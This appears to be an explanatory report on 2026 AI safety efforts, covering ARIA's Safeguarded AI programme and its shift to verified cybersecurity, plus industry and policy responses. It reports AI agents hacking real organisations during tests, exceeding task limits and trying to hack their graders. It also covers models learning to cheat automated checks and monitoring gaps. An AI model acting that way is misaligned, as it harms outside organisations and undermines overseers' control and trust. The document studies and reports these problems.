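Other evidence supports this. AI beat the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of choosing experiments, but it could see its score. In *IdeaTaste*, experts reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI, and they judged the AI's ideas to be furthest behind the human ideas in their chances of success. The AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably not good opportunities that people had missed.

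AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than it speeds up safety research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that companies are automating capabilities research by giving AI tasks with a score to improve, and that safety researchers should create more tasks of this kind. But some safety questions are hard to score. For example, nobody can yet measure whether a technique will keep working on smarter models, because those models do not exist.

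Speeding up the work on guarantees would not make them less late if AI capabilities sped up by the same factor. If AI had doubled the speed of all the work on guarantees from July 2026, the late end of Dalrymple's range would move from 2032 to about 2029, well before his forecast for machines ends in 2031. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were also improving about twice as fast as before. If that pace continued across the industry, the models of 2029 would be about as capable as those of 2032 would otherwise have been.

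## Why did Dalrymple's own programme change course?

Dalrymple's programme changed course because AI improved faster than he had planned for, and because he and ARIA stopped expecting rival powers to agree on a safe way to deploy it. Between autumn 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled its plan to train specialised AI, moved the £18 million set aside for that plan into tools for writing and checking proofs, and switched its main demonstrations from systems like power grids to cybersecurity.

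This history supports his warning to the Guardian, but it isn't independent evidence, because he relied on the same METR measurements for both the change of course and the warning. It does suggest that he meant what he said, since he cancelled a part of the programme that he had designed himself and that accounted for almost a third of its £59 million.

### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

Dalrymple wanted AI to have the kind of safety assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). His thesis for ARIA, first published in February 2024, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what another AI's actions would do in the real world and lets it act only within agreed limits. For a power grid, engineers and AI models would together write a mathematical description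 of the grid and a set of safety rules, and people would review every change. Developers would then train an AI controller whose behaviour was easy to verify mathematically, and the grid operator could use it only after a proof of its safety had been checked.

Each AI model involved would start as a copy of a frontier model and get extra training for its job. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, and Dalrymple hoped to disprove a common objection in each.

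| Technical area | What it would produce | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A language for descriptions, rules and proofs, and a program to check them | Nobody can specify what "safe" means in the real world |
| Machine learning | AI that helps write the descriptions, finds proofs and runs systems in a provably safe way | AI with guarantees could not compete with ordinary AI |
| Applications | Working products for particular industries | Nobody would use them |

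ARIA wanted the programme to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing Britain's electricity grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so even a small improvement there could pay for the whole programme.

### Why rivals might have agreed to it

A gatekeeper does little good if the people with the most powerful AI don't use one. Dalrymple's plan therefore relied on rival powers agreeing to use superhuman AI only with guarantees of this kind. They would not have to trust each other, because each could check the proofs for the other's systems.

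He supported this hope with a simple game between two players, such as two countries. Each player chooses between ordinary AI and AI with guarantees. A score of 1 means winning the race with ordinary AI and avoiding a catastrophic accident, and a score of 0 means an accident happens. The table shows a player's expected score.

| | Rival uses guaranteed AI | Rival uses ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses guaranteed AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
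| Player uses ordinary AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

These numbers are based on assumed accident risks of 50% with ordinary AI and 0.6% with guaranteed AI. Another assumption is that players who hold back must do so for ten years and get only about 17% of the value of ordinary AI during that time.

Each player does best by copying the other. If both are careful, neither gains by switching to ordinary AI, but the same is true if both are reckless. A player should therefore be careful only if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. If q is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is better when:

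0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

This works out to q > 57%. Dalrymple would have needed every government to think its rivals were more likely than not to cooperate, but not to be certain of it.

They would also have needed to share his view of the danger. Suppose a government thinks ordinary AI has only a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Against a careful rival, it expects to win the race 95% of the time, and if it loses, the careful winner shares the benefits. Its expected score from ordinary AI is then:

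(0.95 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.65) ≈ 0.79

This is higher than 0.66, so the government would break the agreement even if it were sure that its rival would keep it. Dalrymple chose 50% without measuring anything, to represent very little confidence either way. The agreement was always fragile because it depended on governments accepting a number that nobody could check.

### Cancelling the specialised AI

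In 2025, ARIA offered an £18 million grant for one organisation to run the whole machine-learning area, with a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025). ARIA had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

ARIA did not award the grant. Dalrymple told his colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the applicants, and Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised he could do that, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. ARIA published this account on 28 November 2025, but the decision may have come nearer the October deadline, since Dalrymple recalled that applications were about to close.

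Dalrymple changed the programme's course because he expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary skills soon anyway. In early 2024, it was reasonable to think that writing proofs about power grids would require a specially trained model. By late 2025, general-purpose models were improving so quickly that an £18 million project might have spent two years building something worse than commercially available models.

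Events have supported him on proofs, which AI can now write extremely well. But the machine-learning area also covered training AI controllers whose behaviour is easy to verify. Companies have much less reason to do that by default, because few customers ask whether a neural network is easy to verify. ARIA could partly avoid the problem by combining an ordinary controller with a monitor and a simpler backup, and proving that the combination is safe. That is still a substantial research problem, and better frontier models won't necessarily solve it.

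### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the applications area next. Nine teams were starting work on it in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had planned to follow their work with a larger round of funding for physical systems, but it dropped that round and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them. ARIA's announcement of the change is undated, but it places the November update "late last year", so it must be from 2026.

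The stated reason was that progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do both useful and harmful things. Dalrymple had wanted to show companies a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. But if anyone can already use a dangerous model through a chatbot, giving grid operators a safer product does little to stop other people from using the dangerous one. ARIA decided it could do more good by strengthening the systems that people might attack with AI.

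The attacks were becoming easier. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

Software also suits formal verification better than a power grid does. A firewall, which decides what data may enter a network, has to handle only the data that reaches it, so its designers can describe every possible input without predicting the weather or how many people will switch on their heating. The change therefore avoids some of the doubts about whether anyone can describe the world accurately enough for a proof to be useful.

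It also narrows what the programme can achieve. A proof about a firewall does not help when a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone, without such tricks, account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave most of that cost in place.

### The end of the hope for agreement

ARIA gave up on coordination for a separate reason. In its May 2026 thesis, it wrote that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had "become less likely", and listed this alongside the unexpected speed of AI progress.

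When Dalrymple explained his change of mind to Labenz in July 2026, he pointed to China's effort to develop its own chips. While every country depends on the same few chipmakers, the governments that control those suppliers can enforce an agreement by threatening to cut off anyone who breaks it. A country that can make its own chips has less to fear from that threat, so in Dalrymple's game, its rivals would have less reason to be 57% sure that it would cooperate.

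The two failed assumptions affected the plan differently. Better general-purpose AI made the gatekeeper easier to build, because ARIA no longer had to train specialised models. This should have made an agreement slightly more attractive, since rivals would have given up less by waiting. The loss of coordination meant that even a finished gatekeeper might not stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI without it. Faster progress also left less time to negotiate, although governments might have refused to cooperate even if AI had improved slowly.

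### New leadership and a new thesis

On 30 April 2026, ARIA reported that Dalrymple had recently handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had worked on it since before it began and had effectively been running it with him. He stayed on as a technical advisor while pursuing a different approach to alignment. ARIA's directors normally serve for three years, so his departure is weak evidence of a disagreement about the new direction.

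In a thesis published in May, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million would go to tools and made "societal resilience" the main goal. On 20 May, ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects. It planned to fund three to six teams to build verified software and an independent team to attack it.

ARIA has since backed eight research projects with £22 million. That announcement is also undated, but ARIA must have chosen the projects after applications closed on 1 July. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and ARIA is still accepting proposals for more.

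### HACMS and seL4

The main precedent for the new plan is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers built formally verified control software for vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people, and expert attackers could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to ARIA's annual report to Parliament.

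One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of a computer each program can use. If an attacker takes over a helicopter's camera software, a reliable kernel can still keep them away from the flight controls. Engineers can therefore get a lot of protection from verifying one small program, even if much of the other software has flaws.

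HACMS showed that this can work on real machines, but it also showed why few companies do it. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is about 344 lines a year for each person. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take:

1,000,000 / 344 ≈ 2,900 person-years

The true figure would probably be higher, because the work has usually grown faster than program size. If AI reduced the human work a hundredfold, the same program would take about 29 person-years, slightly more than seL4 took. That would be practical for software that millions of people depend on.

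Some evidence suggests that AI could reduce the work this much. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

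The models in the 2025 test did not have to write the specifications, which is often the harder part. A specification for zlib that required only getting the original file back would also be met by a program that left every file unchanged, which would be useless for compression. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

### What ARIA's teams are building

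The £18 million supplemented work already under way. In early 2025, ARIA sought three to six software teams to share £14.2 million for the programme's platform and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

Current proof software was made for people, who usually write a few proofs at a time in text files. ARIA wants thousands of AI agents to be able to work on the same system at once. Suppose one agent makes a firewall faster while another changes which data it blocks. Ordinary software for combining changes compares lines of text, so it may accept both changes even if together they let an attacker in.

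ARIA's planned system would store the program, its safety rules and its proofs together, and could require a valid proof with each change. If two changes conflicted, it would identify the rule they broke, and the agents could go back and try something else. It would also avoid rechecking everything after each small change, which matters when the proofs are far larger than any people have written.

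People would spend most of their time on the safety rules and assumptions, which a proof checker cannot evaluate. ARIA is therefore also funding ways to show people unusual cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can supervise many agents. Other researchers are studying how the public should help decide which risks are acceptable.

The programme relies on a common mathematical language for describing systems as different as computer programs and power grids. This language would let someone combine a verified program with a description of the machine it controls. ARIA compares the language it hopes for to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. The language is the most ambitious part of the programme and the most likely to take longer than planned.

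The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week sprints. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, which makes the test harder to pass. The test is also a good check on the specifications, since an attacker may find a route that the designers didn't think to rule out.

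### What has been delivered so far?

Most of the programme's finished work is research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven theory projects as closed and eleven as active. It still describes their main result, a dissertation-length definition of the new language, as an "intended output".

The original applications teams have also produced some useful groundwork. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains. But ARIA never reached the demonstration it had promised in 2024, in which an AI system with a safety guarantee would outperform existing methods in a valuable industry. It cancelled the funding rounds that were supposed to lead to it.

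The whole programme is due to end in late 2027. By then, ARIA expects to have an open-source toolkit and several pieces of verified software that have survived expert attacks. If the first cybersecurity projects started on 1 September 2026 as planned, their teams completed one sprint in late October and have time for about seven more before the projects finish at the end of November 2027. The early sprints will show whether AI can verify larger programs than people could, but widespread use will probably take longer. ARIA expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends.

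### Adaptation or retreat?

Dalrymple's decision to cancel the specialised AI was sound. He had good evidence that companies would build most of it sooner and with far more money, and he stopped before ARIA had awarded the main grant. The teams that had spent months on proposals lost out, but their loss was much smaller than the public's would have been if ARIA had spent £18 million on an outdated project.

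The move to cybersecurity is harder to judge because it was partly a retreat from the programme's original aim. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted to make powerful AI safe to use by controlling how people deployed it, whereas ARIA now mainly wants to limit the damage when someone deploys it unsafely. Verified software could stop an AI system from hacking a water company, but it would not stop the same system from manipulating people or helping someone make a biological weapon.

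The retreat was still reasonable. ARIA is a research funder and could not make the United States and China sign an agreement. Verified software is useful even if only one company adopts it, whereas the original plan needed almost every leading AI developer to take part. ARIA hasn't given up on persuading them. It hopes working examples will change what engineers and governments think is possible, which could help if interest in an agreement returns.

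In both versions of the plan, how much work AI can do depends on how well aligned and reliable it is, a weakness ARIA admits in the new thesis. The tools do not require anyone to trust the AI's proofs, but an AI system trying to undermine the project could still propose specifications with subtle gaps or do poor work. ARIA says it is still asking whether it can assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, the programme may lose much of the help it needs just as the attacks it is preparing for get worse.

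## What was done in 2026 to contain the harms?

AI companies and governments contained some of the harms of advanced AI in 2026, mainly by giving defenders early access to models that are good at hacking and by letting outsiders check more of the companies' work. Dalrymple had described efforts to "control and mitigate the downsides" as the next best thing to reliable AI. But most of the measures were voluntary, and some failed. In the most serious failures, models from four leading developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

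Dalrymple's remark about civilisation "sleepwalking" described January 2026 better than it described December. By the end of the year, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, the head of Anthropic had called for slower progress, and three serious bills were before Congress. But none of the bills had become law, and the leading companies were still releasing stronger models.

### Limiting access and hardening software

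In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Nobody could guarantee that people would use the model safely, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start, which is close to what Dalrymple had in mind.

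The head start lasted about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much defenders gained. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Because defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws rather than exploit them, there is stronger evidence that Anthropic kept a dangerous tool away from attackers than that it gave defenders a much more useful one.

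A company can also keep a dangerous ability scarce only until its rivals develop it. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve nearly all the cyber tasks that Mythos Preview had solved in AISI's tests.

Hardening software gives longer-lasting protection than restricting a model, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever builds the next model, but it is slower. ARIA's cybersecurity projects will run until late 2027, and the hardest work may be replacing old encryption. In early December, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The companies have not published the discoveries, so organisations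 have a chance to replace the old methods before attackers make the same discoveries. They will have to do so in every product that uses those methods.

### Blocking misuse

A company that sells a model to the public has to control how people use it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for subjects such as biological weapons.

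Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, or about 400,000 a day, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August and lowered its February assessment of its safeguards.

The gap lasted almost a year at a company that puts unusual effort into safety, and outsiders who test only the public version of a model could not have noticed it. It does not show that a contractor tried to build a weapon, and Anthropic knows more about its contractors than about an anonymous customer.

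### Models that broke into real systems

The incidents that alarmed people most began as tests. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he drew on an investigation by METR. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage.

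On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems in three tests, and it later found a fourth case. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. All four tests came from the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet.

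The mistake explains how the models reached real computers, but not why they carried on when they saw signs that the computers were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, which it judged to be misaligned. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems that the company had already described in earlier models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

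Anthropic was also slow to find the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026, the month of Dalrymple's interview. It first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, but missed some that belonged in that group, including this one. Anthropic found the case in August, then widened the search to 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although it relies on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

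A separate incident at AISI is harder to blame on a faulty setup. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

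At that rate, a tester who made only ten attempts would still have had about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(34/43)^10 ≈ 10%

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had entered three companies' systems.

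Four developers had similar failures within a few months, so one company's carelessness doesn't explain them well. The incidents are weaker evidence about everyday use, because Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and the testers had asked them to hack something. Still, people increasingly give AI agents long tasks with real internet access, and an agent that ignores limits during a test may also do so during those tasks.

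### What METR concluded in October

In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it still thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this view on several claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes.

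METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

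The reason for the low risk matters because models keep getting more capable. A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly the reassurance could disappear. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is seriously misaligned, capable enough to cause one and able to get past the safeguards:

5% × 1% × 50% = 0.025%

If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold:

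5% × 50% × 50% = 1.25%

To keep the risk at its old level, Anthropic would have to greatly reduce the other two probabilities and would need good evidence that it had succeeded. That evidence is getting harder to collect because models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI.

METR's conclusion is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly quick review based entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They checked the company's argument but did not test its models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. METR's staff have since gained much broader access to Anthropic, which should allow a more thorough check next time.

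### The September call to slow down

On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. His post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026: *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*).

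Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

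The deadline for that forecast falls between March and September 2027, so nobody can check it yet. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardest simulated network makes it less far-fetched. But breaking into one undefended network is very different from keeping control of computers worldwide while security teams try to remove the intruder.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's.
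2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second needs help from governments, partly because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third faces the same obstacle that led ARIA in May to give up on an international agreement.

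Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown could plausibly provide that much time without stopping progress. If models become critically dangerous once the length of task they can complete has doubled four more times, they would reach that point in about 14 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November. If companies halved the pace, safety researchers would have about 14 more months. The extra time would help much less if the companies used it to prepare for faster progress later.

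According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the US Department of War dismissed the idea that AI was escaping human control, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

AI development showed little sign of slowing by December. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, both stronger than the models they replaced. Anthropic paused the release of its next frontier model, but such a pause slows research only if the company also stops using the model to build its successor.

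### Are the alarms overstated?

Critics complained that Coxon offered no evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed nothing new about either company. Forlini thought Coxon would have achieved more by naming particular projects, decisions or laws.

This is a fair criticism of the post as evidence. A reader who doubted on 7 September that the companies were reckless had little reason to change their mind on 8 September. The summer's incidents were much better evidence, because the companies confirmed them and had no obvious reason to invent them. Coxon's resignation does at least suggest he was sincere, because he gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public.

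Amodei's motives are easier to question. Karpf agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A limit that applied equally to every company would help preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Talk of dangerously powerful AI may also impress investors.

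But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Karpf's argument is a good reason to have a government set the pace instead of Anthropic, but a weak reason to think the current pace is safe.

Franzen, a technology journalist, doubted the danger itself. He thought an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people could defend themselves with other, equally powerful AI systems. He was much more worried about people using AI to hurt others.

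Franzen's first argument is weak, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. The models that broke into real systems were among the most capable ever built, and they still put a narrow task ahead of the people it affected. His second argument is better, because defenders with equally good AI could probably stop many attacks if their own systems were reliable and did not share the attacker's flaws. The need for such systems is also a reason to fund the safety research his critics want, and Franzen himself supports international and industry cooperation on AI security.

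METR's assessment may be the best evidence for a calmer view. METR investigated the worst incident of the year, examined Anthropic's case in detail and still thought the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans are less confident than the sceptics. In October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

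Another September poll, by Blue Rose Research, found that 64% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen mentions that the firm is aligned with the Democrats and that a think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The firm also dated its results to 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, when alarm may have been at its peak. The other two polls make it unlikely that the wording or that week's news alone explains the worry.

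People can worry about AI without voting on it, and the level of worry varies by region. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This is a problem for the last step of Amodei's plan, because governments whose citizens are excited about AI have less reason to agree to slow it down.

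### A voluntary accord and three bills

In late September, Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on what he calls "Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

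The accord has had at least one practical consequence. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If people outside the companies can read the auditors' reports, those reports will be a better test of the accord than the signing ceremony.

Congress considered AI bills but passed none. House committees approved eleven over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September called "Rogue AI", where METR's president told senators they needed reliable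 facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

By 4 December, there were three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
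| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The proposals became tougher during the year. The original FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans introduced in July with Democratic support, would have set uniform national standards to keep rules from varying by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws.

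The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for. It would let the government limit the growth of AI capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also have models tested before companies used them internally.

Its main weakness is the timetable. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of task models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times before then:

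2^(18/3.6) = 32

The rules would therefore first apply to models that could do tasks about 32 times as long as those today's models can do. Congress would also have to pass the bill, which has one Republican backer. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, which should help, but Trump could veto anything that does not have very broad support.

### Britain's position

Britain relied mainly on AISI's tests, ARIA's cybersecurity projects and companies' voluntary safety commitments. AISI was probably the most useful, since it exposed Mythos 5's behaviour in August. But AISI is not a regulator, so if it found that the next American model was too dangerous to release, British ministers would have to persuade the company or the White House to hold it back.

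## Why does Dalrymple also expect AI to turn out well?

Dalrymple expects AI to turn out well because he thinks the best models have learned from human writing what it means to be good. He also thinks that as they improve themselves, they will mostly become morally better as well as more capable. In January 2026, the month of the Guardian interview, he put the risk of disaster at 5–8%, which he still called "unacceptable". By July he put it below 5%.

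Research from 2026 supports part of this by showing that rewarding a model for passing automated checks can teach it to put the checks ahead of the people it works for. The research gives much less support to his belief that AI companies will notice and correct the problem. His strongest evidence comes from his own long conversations with AI models, which he admits should not convince anyone else.

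### From over 70% to under 5%

Dalrymple gave the 5–8% figure in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a written conversation with Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety. He made much the same case, without giving an overall probability, in *Dialogue*, a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, who wants to slow AI down.

Both conversations took place in January 2026, according to the notes to the July episode of The Cognitive Revolution. The one with Vals includes a link to something Dalrymple posted on 15 January, so it took place at least 11 days after the Guardian published its interview. He told both Vals and Alfour that his views had shifted over the previous year, so he had not suddenly changed his mind after the Guardian interview.

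In July, according to the podcast's machine-made transcript, Dalrymple said his "P doom is less than 5% now". P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. He said his figure had been "in the 70s" in 2022, and he divided the remaining 5% into five dangers of about one percentage point each:

1. He is wrong that capable AI tends to become wise.
2. Solar farms for AI take the land that people need to grow food.
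3. Somebody uses AI to make a disease that kills everyone.
4. A country attacks with military AI, wrongly believing that it has the advantage.
5. Two powerful but violent coalitions go to war.

One percentage point is very little for the first danger. If there were a 30% chance that he was wrong about wisdom, and a 20% chance that the error would lead to catastrophe, that danger alone would add six percentage points. The total is low only if his theory is very probably right or if being wrong would rarely be catastrophic.

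The 5% also leaves out outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. He put the chance of a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power at 20 or 30%.

At eight, Dalrymple read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and came to expect that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. He lost that confidence after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat a version that had learned from them. This suggested that an AI system could become extremely capable without picking up any human values. He regained his optimism in 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to answer his questions in ways he found wise. He thought the later Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were worse, but that Claude Fable 5 was "back on track".

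### How training could make a model good

AI companies first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing. To predict it well, the model has to learn the ideas people use, including ideas about right and wrong. Dalrymple thinks human writing is slightly more good than evil on average, so the model starts with a slight inclination towards good. AlphaGo Zero did not start with this inclination because it learned only by playing against itself.

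He also thinks that good traits come together, as bad ones do. His main evidence is the work on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models on insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Dalrymple gives the example of a model that praises Hitler when asked about its favourite politician. If teaching a model one bad habit makes it worse in general, teaching it a good one might make it better. This is plausible, but those experiments tested only bad habits. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought a recent paper had shown the same effect with good habits, but he could not remember who wrote it.

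Later training can move the model either way. Dalrymple favours training in which an AI judges answers against written principles, as Anthropic does with a document it calls Claude's constitution. He distrusts training that rewards a model whenever its code passes a test, because code that cheats may also pass.

A simplified example shows why the judge matters so much. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. If cheating passes the test 90% of the time and honest work passes 30% of the time, the odds of cheating triple every round. After five rounds they are:

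(1/99) × 3^5 ≈ 2.45 to 1

The model now cheats 71% of the time. If a better judge lets only 10% of the cheats through, the odds of cheating instead fall by two-thirds every round, and after five rounds the model cheats about once in 24,000 attempts.

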